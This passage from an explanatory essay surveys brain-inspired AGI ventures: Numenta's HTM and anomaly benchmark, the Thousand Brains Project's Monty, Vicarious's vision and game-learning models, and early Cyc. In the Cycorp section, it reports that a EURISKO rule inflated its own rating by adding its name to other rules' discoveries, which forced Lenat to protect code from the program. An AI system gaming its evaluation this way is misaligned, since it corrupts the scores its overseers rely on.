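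Sparse patterns are useful because they hardly ever resemble each other by accident. Suppose we pick two of them at random. Each active minicolumn in the first has a 40 in 2,048 chance of being active in the second, so on average the two patterns share 40 × 40 / 2,048 = 0.78 minicolumns. About 45 percent of pairs share none. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that two random patterns share at least half of their active minicolumns is:

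P(20 or more shared) = sum over k from 20 to 40 of C(40, k) × C(2008, 40 − k) / C(2048, 40) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

Two unrelated sparse patterns have about a 1 in 40 trillion trillion chance of sharing at least half their active minicolumns. An HTM system can therefore treat two patterns that share half as versions of one thing, even if noise has scrambled the other half. This wouldn't work with dense patterns, because if 1,024 of the 2,048 minicolumns were active each time, two unrelated patterns would share about 512, or half of their active minicolumns, by chance.

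The next step is to remember sequences. Suppose the system has seen the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y many times. When it reaches C, it can predict the next letter only if it has kept track of whether the sequence began with A or X. HTM does this by putting 32 cells in each minicolumn. The letter B always activates the same 40 minicolumns, but one cell in each fires after A and a different one fires after X. The two versions of B lead to two versions of C, one of which predicts D and the other Y.

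The right cells fire because each cell also has connections to cells elsewhere in the sheet. When enough of those cells are active together, they prime the cell, in effect predicting that its minicolumn is about to become active. If the prediction is correct, the primed cell fires first and suppresses its neighbours. If nothing predicted the input, all 32 cells in each selected minicolumn fire, so 1,280 cells are active instead of 40. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, explains that this dense response marks the input as unexpected and also activates every stored context in which it could occur. The system can then use the inputs that follow to identify which sequence it is in.

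Learning strengthens the connections that led to correct predictions and weakens those that led to wrong ones. It happens with every input, so there is no separate training phase. Most neural networks instead learn by passing errors back through all their layers, which Hawkins does not believe the brain does.

### Selling predictions, then speed

A system that learns continuously and needs no labelled examples is well suited to anomaly detection, which means watching a stream of data, such as the load on a server, and raising an alarm when something odd happens. Numenta built a product called Grok for this purpose and released its underlying code as open-source software in 2013. The basic calculation is short:

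anomaly score = 1 − (active minicolumns that the system predicted / all active minicolumns)

If the system predicted 30 of the 40 active minicolumns, the score is 0.25. Some data are always erratic, so the software compares recent scores with their longer history and raises an alarm only when they are higher than usual.

Numenta also created a public test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad described in *Evaluating Real-Time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015). It has 58 files of real and artificial data, with the anomalies labeled. Detectors have to read each file in order, without looking ahead. They gain more points for early alarms and lose points for false ones. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. In Numenta's later results, HTM scored about 70, against 47 for a detector from Twitter and 11 for random alarms. An outside developer's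 program scored 69.9, so HTM had practically no lead even on Numenta's own test.

The test also has problems. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), Wu and Keogh examined several popular benchmarks, including Numenta's, and found many trivially easy problems and wrong labels. For example, the labels for Numenta's data on New York taxi rides omit several unusual days, so a detector that correctly flagged those days would lose points.

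In *Continuous Online Sequence Learning with an Unsupervised Neural Network Model* (2016), Numenta's Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins reported that HTM predicted taxi passenger numbers about as accurately as an LSTM, then the standard type of neural network for sequences. HTM adapted faster when they altered the data to move some demand from mornings to nights. In an independent study, *Hierarchical temporal memory and recurrent neural networks for time series prediction* (2020), Struye and Latré found that HTM no longer had an advantage once they had carefully tuned the rival networks.

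These results are respectable for an unusual method from a small company. But customers had little reason to replace familiar tools with one that was about as good, and predicting taxi demand is far from general intelligence.

Numenta then applied the idea of sparsity to ordinary neural networks. A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying numbers, and if most of the numbers are zero, suitable software can skip them. The company used this method on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. This way of making rivals' systems cheaper to run became the most saleable product of Hawkins's neuroscience. *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (Quach, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Numenta was earning revenue by working with Intel and others to sell machine-learning services to businesses.

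### The Thousand Brains theory

Meanwhile, Hawkins and his colleagues had found a gap in their theory. HTM can predict the next note of a tune because the notes come in a fixed order. But if you run a finger over a coffee mug, what you feel next depends on which way you move. To predict it, the brain has to know where on the mug the finger is.

Their answer was the Thousand Brains theory, which they developed from 2017 onwards. It concerns cortical columns, which are larger than HTM's minicolumns. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) puts each cortical column's diameter at roughly 300 to 600 micrometres, and the human neocortex has hundreds of thousands of them. The theory proposes that every column has a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, for each object it has learned. The column stores what it senses at each location, such as a smooth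 curve, a rim, or a handle 4 centimetres to the side. When the finger moves, the column updates its location and predicts what it should feel there.

Hawkins thinks that columns at every stage of visual processing learn models of whole objects. In the more common view, early areas of the cortex detect edges, later ones combine the edges into shapes, and only the last few represent whole objects. In Hawkins's theory, a column connected to one fingertip can learn the entire mug, given enough movement. The brain therefore holds thousands of models of the same mug, which gives the theory its name.

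The brain needs a way to reach a single conclusion from so many models. Suppose three fingers touch an object at once. The first finger's column narrows the object down to a mug or a bowl, the second's to a mug or a soup can, and the third's to a mug or a jug. Long-range connections between the columns let them compare their candidates, and only the mug fits all three. Hawkins calls this voting. It explains how people can recognise something from a single grasp or glance, whereas one finger would have to explore it for a while.

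Grid cells, which track an animal's position as it moves around a room, give the theory some biological support because they show that brains compute locations. The theory proposes that similar cells in one of the lower layers of each column track the sensor's location on an object, while cells in a middle layer represent what is there. Quach says that nobody can fully test the theory today. Even if it is wrong about the brain, it could still be a good design for a machine.

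### How Monty recognises a mug

Viviane Clay, a neuroscience and machine-learning researcher, led the effort to turn the theory into software, which the team called Monty after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), by Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, describes Monty as a simple, first-generation system. Its "learning modules" do the job of columns without simulating neurons, and each receives data from a sensor that covers only a small patch of an object.

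A learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, which way up it is, and where on it the sensor is. After every movement the module makes two updates to each hypothesis:

```
location = previous location + movement, rotated to fit the object
evidence = previous evidence + match between prediction and sensation
```

The rotation is necessary because the same movement leads to different parts of the object under different hypotheses. Moving 8 centimetres upwards might take the sensor from the base to the rim of an upright mug, but from the rim to the base of an upside-down one. If a hypothesis predicts a rim and the sensor finds a flat wall, the evidence for that hypothesis falls. The slope of the surface affects the evidence most. A wrong colour can't reduce it, because the same mug could be painted a different colour.

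Monty takes the slope at the first point it senses and calculates how each known object would have to be turned to produce that slope there, rather than trying a fixed list of orientations. This lets it test orientations that weren't in its training. It stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others, or after a set number of steps.

A module can also use its models to decide where to look. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it sends the sensor to the point where the two shapes differ most, which is on the mug's handle. When there are several modules, each adjusts its votes to account for the distance between the sensors. The modules therefore have to agree on what the object is, where it is, and which way it is facing.

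### The 2025 results

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first thorough test of Monty, using 77 household objects from a standard robotics collection. Training and testing took place in a simulator, with one object at a time. During training, Monty saw each object from 14 angles and was given its identity and orientation. It then had to identify the objects and their orientations itself.

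| Test | Correct object | Median orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Same orientations as in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, noise, and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would be right 1.3 percent of the time. The last row is the most impressive, since Monty had never been shown the objects in the wrong colour and many of them have similar shapes. The orientation errors are slightly understated because they cover only the trials in which Monty identified the right object.

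Choosing where to look helped only slightly, even though the theory is built around movement. With a sensor that already followed the object's contours, seeking out the most informative point raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding modules that voted reduced the number of steps much more, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that take in a whole image at once. To make the comparison fairer, they stopped Monty from moving around the objects. After one view of each object, Monty named objects correctly about 50 percent of the time, while a transformer trained from scratch managed about 30 percent even after 75 passes over the same images. After eight views Monty reached 88 percent, although its average error in orientation was 46 degrees. Only a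 transformer already trained on 14 million other images could match Monty at naming objects, and it was much worse at estimating orientation.

In another test, the systems learned the objects one after another, without going back to earlier ones. The transformer forgot old objects as it learned new ones, a well-known weakness called catastrophic forgetting, while Monty forgot very little. Training Monty also took 528 million times less computation than training the transformer that had learned from 14 million images.

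That last number is misleading because it includes all of the transformer's general training, which would help with thousands of tasks besides this test on 77 objects. Monty also starts with a great deal of knowledge about geometry, which the transformer had to learn from pictures. Its programmers gave it three-dimensional coordinates, the rules for rotating them, and a sensor that measures the slope of a surface. The researchers wanted both systems to learn from the same material, so they didn't train the transformer on slightly altered copies of the images, a standard way to get more out of limited data. Monty's memory for old objects is less surprising given that it stores each object separately, so learning about a fork doesn't affect its model of a mug.

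Leadholm and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that Monty has about 4 million stored values, against the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier system using reference frames resisted forgetting even with a fixed amount of memory. So the benefit seems to come from learning locally and not just from adding storage. But another program with built-in geometry would have been a better comparison. They describe a 2014 robotic system by Browatzki and colleagues as the closest earlier work, but compared Monty only with transformers.

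They say they are not trying to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems. The Thousand Brains Project's forum announcement, *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!*, said without qualification that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers".

### The independent nonprofit

By this time Monty was no longer a Numenta project. In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project had become a separate nonprofit, with Clay as executive director and seven other full-time staff. That would put it in the second-smallest of Fitzgerald and colleagues' size classes. Hawkins joined the nonprofit's board, stayed on Numenta's, and continued to take part in the research. Numenta kept the business of speeding up transformers. It promised not to enforce its patents against people using the Thousand Brains approach, and Monty's code was already free for anyone to use, including commercially.

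The Thousand Brains Project told its community that independence would protect it from a corporate buyer who might shelve the research, as Microsoft had dissolved Maluuba. It also said that investors in Numenta's current technology usually had different interests from people who wanted to fund Monty. Independence is a sensible solution to a problem many of these ventures face. A company with a saleable product and a distant scientific goal will always be tempted to put its money into the product.

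A nonprofit still needs donors. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), shows a May 2024 award of $2,690,496 for 24 months' work aimed at producing affordable health care applications for poorer countries. That is about $1.3 million a year, roughly enough to pay eight people. The term ended in May 2026. Bill Gates had reviewed Hawkins's book on the theory in 2021, and Hawkins told Quach that the foundation had approached Numenta because it saw limitations in current AI.

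In 2025 the team moved a sensor in the real world for the first time and held a robot hackathon. Clay presented the plans for 2026 in the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026). The team planned to add core capabilities, make the software more reliable, attract more contributors, and start a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage outsiders to build demonstrations with Monty.

The Thousand Brains Project spent the first quarter of 2026 mostly on groundwork. According to its *2026/04* (2026), the team merged 197 code changes and got a prototype working with MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many roboticists use. It also finished a research prototype of a sensor for flat patterns and improved Monty's handling of objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. A new feature called burst sampling makes Monty generate new hypotheses when even its best one stops gaining evidence,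 as might happen when the sensor slides from one object to another. The team also released code and a challenge for medical ultrasound, where an operator has to move a probe to see inside a patient. Ultrasound suits Monty and is close to what the Gates Foundation wanted.

Movement and change are the biggest gaps. *Object Behaviors*, part of the project's documentation, says the theory explains how a system learns the static structure of the world, and treats movements such as a stapler opening and closing as an extension. The team spent part of early 2026 discussing actions and causality, which a system would have to understand before it could do much more than recognise things.

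In November 2026 Goria, an outside researcher, made some progress on this. Goria used four simulated boxes that looked and felt identical but had different weights hidden inside, so Monty could not tell them apart. He added a step in which Monty watches a box fly through the air and checks how well each hypothesis explains its motion. After a few throws, Monty could identify the box. It inferred how the mass was distributed inside each box, but it did not learn any physics, because Goria supplied the laws of motion. Still, he had extended the software in a useful way, and the nonprofit was set up to encourage such work by outsiders.

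### Is it a different kind of intelligence?

In more than 20 years, Hawkins has not produced a competitive general system. HTM had a modest use in anomaly detection before Numenta moved on from it, and Monty can recognise 77 objects. Quach reports that Hawkins's critics think he pursues grand ideas and theory at the expense of practical applications. Hawkins told Quach, "I didn't know how back then. Now I do," so he seems to accept that the earlier work was premature.

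The project's researchers reply that they are building something different from a language model and that people should not judge it by the same tests. A child learns what a cup is by handling a few cups, and can learn about spoons the next day without forgetting about cups. Clay and colleagues want machines that learn like this, from little data and through their own movements. The 2025 results give some support to this, since Monty learned quickly and did not forget. Slow progress is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because neural networks took decades to become the best method for most things, even with far more people working on them than have ever worked on Monty.

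However, neural networks gained support because they improved steadily as they grew, and nobody has shown that Monty does the same. It may even be hard to scale up. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the computation Monty needs to recognise an object rises in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, so with 7,700 objects each recognition would take about 100 times as much computation. They expect future versions to avoid this by merging similar models and sharing parts between them. That is plausible, but it depends on a way of handling composite objects that the team was still developing in 2026.

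The reply is also hard to reconcile with the theory's ambitions. Hawkins believes that the neocortex uses reference frames for everything, including mathematics and ideas about society, and this is the reason for thinking that a machine built on them could become generally intelligent. It is therefore fair to criticize Monty for being unable to hold a conversation, as it would not be if Monty were only meant to help robots and ultrasound operators. Language models can already discuss both mathematics and society, while Monty has only been tested on physical objects. It is not obvious what the coordinates of an idea like democracy would be, or what it would mean to move a sensor across it.

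## Vicarious

Dileep George left Numenta sharing Hawkins's belief that the neocortex is one circuit repeated many times. In 2010 he and Scott Phoenix, who had run a small company that analysed touchscreen data, founded Vicarious in the San Francisco Bay Area to build human-level AI on that idea. They eventually raised more than $250 million, about twice what Sanctuary AI had raised by 2024. Lack of money could explain the slow progress of most ventures in the 2020 survey, but it is a less plausible explanation for Vicarious.

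### What the investors were buying

Phoenix and George asked their investors to be patient. Phoenix said in 2013 that he did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* put the wait for a proper product at 15 or 20 years. Vicarious was a flexible-purpose corporation, a Californian type of for-profit company that can put social benefit ahead of profit, so shareholders had less reason to expect quick returns.

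The Washington Times (2014) reported that Vicarious wanted to reproduce in software the part of the brain responsible for sight, movement, language and mathematics. Phoenix said the result would be a computer that thinks like a person, "except it doesn't ...". He told ZDNet that the investors saw AI as a technology on the scale of the car or the telephone, and probably far bigger. Investors with that view can sensibly back a company even if it has only a small chance of success.

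Many of Vicarious's backers were very rich people from the technology industry. Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million round in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined a $40 million round in March 2014, and Jeff Bezos added to it a few weeks later, along with founders of Yahoo, Skype and Salesforce. That November, FinSMEs reported a $12 million investment from the investment arm of ABB, which makes industrial robots. Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, led a $50 million round in 2017. These rounds come to $117 million, less than half the total Vicarious later gave on its website.

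### How the Recursive Cortical Network sees

Vicarious started with vision. Its Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) is a generative model, which means that it represents how an image could have come about and can produce new images. It recognises objects by searching for the combination that would best account for the pixels, whereas most neural networks for image recognition learn to map pixels directly to a label such as "cat".

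RCN stores an object's shape separately from its surface. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) point out that people can recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. The visual cortex has separate groups of columns for edges and for patches of surface, which they take as a hint that the brain makes the same division.

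RCN can be understood as drawing a letter A from the top down. The letter consists of a few large parts, such as the peak and the crossbar. Each part consists of smaller parts, and so on down to short edges at particular angles. Because every part can shift slightly, the model can draw many different As. If the parts shifted independently, the outline would break, so RCN has sideways connections that make neighbouring parts move together.

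RCN then uses the outline to model the surface. It divides the image into small patches and treats neighbouring patches as similar in appearance unless a contour runs between them. A striped A and a plain A can therefore have the same outline, so the model does not have to learn the letter twice.

Recognition runs this process backwards. The model wants the most probable set of letters given the image, and Bayes' rule gives it a way to compare the possibilities:

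P(letters | image) ∝ P(image | letters) × P(letters)

The first term on the right is how likely those letters are to produce this image, and the second is how likely the letters were before the image was seen. There are too many combinations of letters, positions and distortions to check them all, so the parts of the network pass messages to each other instead. Evidence for edges travels up the network and suggests possible letters, and predictions travel back down about where those letters' other edges should be.

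The downward messages matter because small areas of an image are often ambiguous. George and colleagues give the example of "un" written so closely that the middle looks like an "m". On the first upward pass, "m" may be the strongest candidate, but "un" accounts for all the strokes and "m" doesn't. Once the model has selected "un", it no longer counts the middle strokes as evidence for an "m", which statisticians call explaining away.

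This lets the same trained model name an object, separate it from others that overlap it, and fill in its hidden edges, tasks that usually need different neural networks. The model can also learn from single letters and then read them in a crowded string, because it represents objects separately from their backgrounds. But no known method guarantees even an approximately correct answer in a network with this many loops. George and colleagues found that the order of the messages made a big difference, and they based a good order on the timing of activity in the visual cortex.

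### Breaking CAPTCHAs

Vicarious tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites asked visitors to type to prove they were human. In October 2013, Vicarious (2013) announced success rates of up to 90 percent on the versions used by Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. A Reuters story in Euro Weekly News (2013) gave a higher range of 90 to 97 percent. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve just 1 percent of them. The company called its result passing the "first Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell it from a person.

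Outside researchers were sceptical, mostly because Vicarious had shown a demonstration but had not published its method. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, told Scientific American he had heard about 50 such claims before. Yann LeCun, a leading neural-network researcher, said other people also had impressive brain-inspired vision systems and had published results that anyone could compare. Nils Nilsson, a historian of AI who had taught George at Stanford, thought it was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. Greg Mori, a computer-vision researcher, told Reuters that people in Bangladesh would solve seven CAPTCHAs a minute for 50 cents an hour. That is about a tenth of a cent each, so a program that did the same job was worth little to a spammer.

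George defended the secrecy by saying that academic papers tie researchers to a one-year horizon, whereas Vicarious wanted to make longer-term bets. Phoenix said he also did not want to give spammers ideas. After the method appeared in 2017, he told The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online* (2017) that the wait had given websites time to update their systems. These explanations are reasonable, but for four years nobody outside the company could check its best-known result.

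The paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, came out in *Science* in October 2017, and Vicarious released a version of the code. The accuracy figures were lower than in 2013. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one RCN model solved 66.6 percent of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 percent of BotDetect's, 57.4 percent of Yahoo's and 57.1 percent of PayPal's. Vicarious could get up to 90 percent only by tuning a model to a single style, a condition it had left out of the 2013 press release. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) put human accuracy on reCAPTCHA at 87.4 percent.

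RCN was more impressive for how little training it needed. For reCAPTCHA, it needed only five clean examples of each character. A rival neural network scored 89.9 percent, well above RCN, but had trained on 2.3 million CAPTCHA images. Simanaitis (2017) quotes the researchers' estimate that the network needed 50,000 times as much training data. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply when the letters were slightly further apart than in training, while RCN's hardly changed. On a test of reading text in photographs, RCN beat neural networks while using 300 times less data.

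Another program had convincingly defeated reCAPTCHA before RCN did. *New Cognitive Deep-Learning CAPTCHA* reports that a neural network presented by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 solved 99.8 percent of the tests. Anyone with enough labelled images could already break reCAPTCHA by ordinary means, but Vicarious contributed a way to do it with very few images.

George had gone further in 2013, saying that an algorithm that solves vision in general is "a general AI system" and that CAPTCHAs were a stepping stone to one. The company later quoted Douglas Hofstadter's remark that the central problem in AI is to understand the letter A. The neural networks that solved CAPTCHAs were plainly not general, so solving CAPTCHAs was a poor milestone. Vicarious could reply that those networks had learned one style by brute force and did not understand letters, and the spacing test supports this.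 But letters also suit RCN because they are flat, with crisp outlines and usually a plain filling, whereas a photograph of a dog in long grass has few clean contours.

The underlying disagreement is about how many assumptions to build into an algorithm. George and colleagues argue that no algorithm can learn everything efficiently. The more an algorithm assumes about the world, the faster it learns, but the fewer problems it can solve. They think that evolution found a good compromise, and that copying the brain's assumptions is the quickest route to AGI. They give the example of QR codes, which people find almost impossible to remember but a neural network can easily learn to classify. People seem to have assumptions about natural shapes that the network lacks.

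They expected models like RCN to win "in the longer term" because they need less data and cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but so far this has not happened. The builders of large neural networks found much more data and computing power, and with enough of both, a network can learn much of what Vicarious had put in by hand. RCN's advantage is greatest when examples are scarce, but there are plenty of pictures of text to train on.

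### Learning the rules of a game

Vicarious's other main idea was about cause and effect. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) described in *Schema Networks* a program that learns the rules of a simple world and uses them to plan. They tested it on Breakout, an old video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

The program stores its knowledge as schemas, a term from Gary Drescher's 1991 book on how a machine might build an understanding of the world. A schema is a short list of conditions and one result. For example, if the ball is moving up and a brick is directly above it, the brick will disappear. The player's action can be one of the conditions. A schema applies to any ball and any brick, wherever they are on the screen, so the program does not need to relearn it when someone rearranges the bricks.

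Two formulas connect the schemas to what happens next:

P(schema active) = P(condition 1) × P(condition 2) × ...

P(result) = 1 − (1 − P(schema 1 active)) × (1 − P(schema 2 active)) × ...

The first means that a schema needs all its conditions to be met. The second means that any one schema is enough to produce the result, so a ball can change direction because it hit the paddle or because it hit a wall. An extra rule for positions keeps an object where it is unless a schema moves it.

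To learn the schemas, the program records what was near each object at one moment and what happened to the object at the next. It then looks for a set of rules that makes this quantity small:

share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions in the rules

The constant C sets how strongly the program favors simple schemas. Finding the best possible set of schemas would take far too long except in tiny worlds, so the program adds one at a time. It searches for a schema that never makes a false prediction in the recorded data, removes any unneeded conditions, sets aside the cases that schema explains, and repeats the process on the rest.

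Planning works backwards from a reward. The program first roughly checks which rewards it might reach soon and picks the earliest. It searches for a schema that could produce that reward, then for ways to meet the schema's conditions, and so on back to an action it can take now. If the chain fails, it tries another reward. It also looks for ways to avoid penalties without giving up the reward.

Kansky and colleagues compared the Schema Network with A3C, then one of the best methods for learning games by trial and error with a neural network. A3C learns which actions tend to lead to reward and has no explicit model of the game. It trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and the Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. Both then played altered games with no further training. For the last row of the table, both had trained on 200,000 frames of a different game that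 mixed rewarding and penalised bricks.

| Altered game | A3C | A3C given object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Good bricks on one side, bad on the other | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

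The first row shows the effect of moving the paddle up by a few pixels. This would hardly trouble a person, but it ruined A3C's game, while the Schema Network did about as well as in standard Breakout, where it averaged 36.3. The comparison also favored A3C in one way, because its scores in the first four games are averages of the best two of five training attempts, while the Schema Network's are averages of all five. Kansky and colleagues also tested Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C meant to carry knowledge from one task to the next. Unlike the Schema Network, which needed no extra training to cope with the wall in the middle, these needed a considerable amount.

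The last test is less convincing. It was meant to show whether the programs had learned that the colour of the brick causes the reward. The Schema Network scored 4.2 points higher than A3C, but its scores typically varied by 4.3 points from game to game, and A3C's varied by more.

The more serious limitation is that the Schema Network did not have to identify objects from the screen image. Kansky and colleagues gave it a list of objects, with a label for every pixel of the paddle. They gave A3C similar labels in the middle column, so the comparison was fair, but objects in the real world are not labelled in advance. The game was also completely predictable, and every condition was either true or false. They acknowledged these limitations and planned to extend the method to messier settings. RCN was an obvious candidate to supply the labels, but these experiments did not connect it to the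 Schema Network. Vicarious had one program that could read and another that could plan, and a general AI would have to do both at once.

### From AGI to pallets

Phoenix told Fortune (2015) that AI-controlled robots might one day clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients or build on Mars. Vicarious ended up supplying robots, as a complete service, that gathered parts into sets (kitting) and stacked boxes for transport (palletizing). Its customers included Pitney Bowes, a mailing and shipping company. It also bought Akasha Imaging, which made vision systems for robots.

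The company presented this as the first step of its original plan. A roadmap on its website started with industrial applications and ended with human-level AI, beside a similar chart of Amazon's growth from a bookshop to an "everything store". Robots suit that plan better than the market predictions Webmind tried to sell, because a robot that can handle unfamiliar objects needs some of the abilities a general AI would need. But warehouse operators pay to have boxes put on the right pallet, and special cameras and careful engineering may achieve that sooner than a theory of the neocortex.

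In April 2022 Vicarious agreed to sell its business to Intrinsic, an industrial robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Neither side disclosed the price (The Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious for undisclosed sum*, 2022). Clark (*Import AI 293*, 2022) found the deal "slightly strange" because it split the company in two. Phoenix joined Intrinsic as chief product and revenue officer, along with a large group of engineers and business staff. George and a smaller research team went to DeepMind, which had started in the same year as Vicarious.

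Phoenix stayed for a year and then became a partner at Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, according to TEDAI's *Scott Phoenix*. In January 2023 Intrinsic laid off 40 people. The Information reported that this was nearly a fifth of the staff and came amid wider cuts at Alphabet's newer businesses, so the layoffs are weak evidence about the quality of what Intrinsic had bought. In February 2026 Intrinsic moved into Google itself. The American Bazaar reported that it would remain a distinct unit but work closely with DeepMind and use Google's Gemini models. Whatever remains of the Vicarious robotics business is now part of a unit that plans to use the kind of large neural network Vicarious's founders had hoped to improve on.

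### A failure or a sale of talent?

Vicarious failed to build AGI. Phoenix had never promised full AI before 2028, so the company did not miss its deadline, but the founders sold it six years before that date with nothing close to full AI. No leading system today appears to be based on RCN or Schema Networks. Without the sale price, it is unclear whether the investors lost money.

The ending seems best described as a sale of talent. Intrinsic said it was buying a business with customers, but it planned to use the combined team to build a software platform for people who program robots, which is a different product from Vicarious's ready-made service, and the researchers went elsewhere. Vicarious also had modest scientific success. It published in leading venues, released code, and identified a real weakness in the neural networks of 2017, which needed vast amounts of data and could fail at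 a video game if someone changed the paddle's position.

Vicarious was less constrained by money than almost any other venture of its kind, and it had about 12 years. That is evidence against the idea that brain-inspired AGI needed only generous funding. The evidence is inconclusive because $250 million spread over those years is only slightly more than Javaheri's estimate of the cost of training Gemini Ultra once, and nobody has tried RCN at anything like that scale.

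George is still pursuing the approach to AGI he took at Vicarious. In February 2026 he left DeepMind to lead AGI research at Astera, a nonprofit founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the work more than $1 billion over the next decade, about four times what Vicarious raised.

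## Cycorp, Aigo and GoodAI

Vicarious depended on rich investors, and its founders sold it after 12 years. Of the other companies on the 2020 list, Cycorp relied on government and business contracts, Aigo funded itself by selling a simpler version of its technology to large companies, and GoodAI started with its founder's own money. Each of the three had the same leader for many years and a settled theory of intelligence that few people were in a position to challenge.

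### From EURISKO to Cyc

Doug Lenat, who founded Cycorp, first became known for a program called the Automated Mathematician, which he wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but eventually stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat decided that its rules could take it no further, so he designed his next program, EURISKO, to invent and revise its own rules.

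In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a tournament for a tabletop game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. It won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first victory and the program 40 percent, because he had checked its work every morning and deleted the bad ideas. One of the rules it invented earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to put some of the code where EURISKO could not change it.

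EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. A doctor who is stuck might think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy, but only if the doctor knows something about armies. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down such background knowledge by hand, at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's national computing programme. *Why AI is only Half the Answer* (Lenat, 2018) dates the project's move into a separate company, Cycorp, to the end of 1994.

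### Writing down what everyone knows

Cyc is the largest example of the oldest approach in AI, writing knowledge down by hand. Most of the knowledge Cyc needs is too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. People rely on such facts when they read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same.

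Cycorp's staff looked for missing knowledge by reading ordinary text and asking what the writer had assumed. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". (Gary Marcus co-founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought.) Here "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if the sentence said "roof" instead of "head". To tell the difference, Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff made each fact as general as they could before entering it, for instance by saying that animals have heads.

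Good generalisations save a lot of work. It would take about 100 million rules to tell Cyc separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is a trout, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the staff connected Cyc to the biologists' classification of species and added a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Most everyday rules have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. Lenat's team therefore put each assertion into one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The rule about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, and the rule about darkness belongs to another, so Cyc can keep both without contradicting itself. It can also have a context for stories in which vampires exist. If Cyc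 uses an assertion from one context in another, it must also bring along any assumptions that the two contexts don't share.

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus give an example of Cyc's reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? No one has told Cyc the answer, but it has some general rules, such as this one:

(∀x)(∀y) (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)

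This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Cyc begins by assuming the opposite of what it wants to show, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction:

1. The girl is the person's daughter, and daughters are children.
2. People love their children, so the person loves her.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
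4. She had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

The last step contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes. If someone asks why, it can show the steps and the source of each rule.

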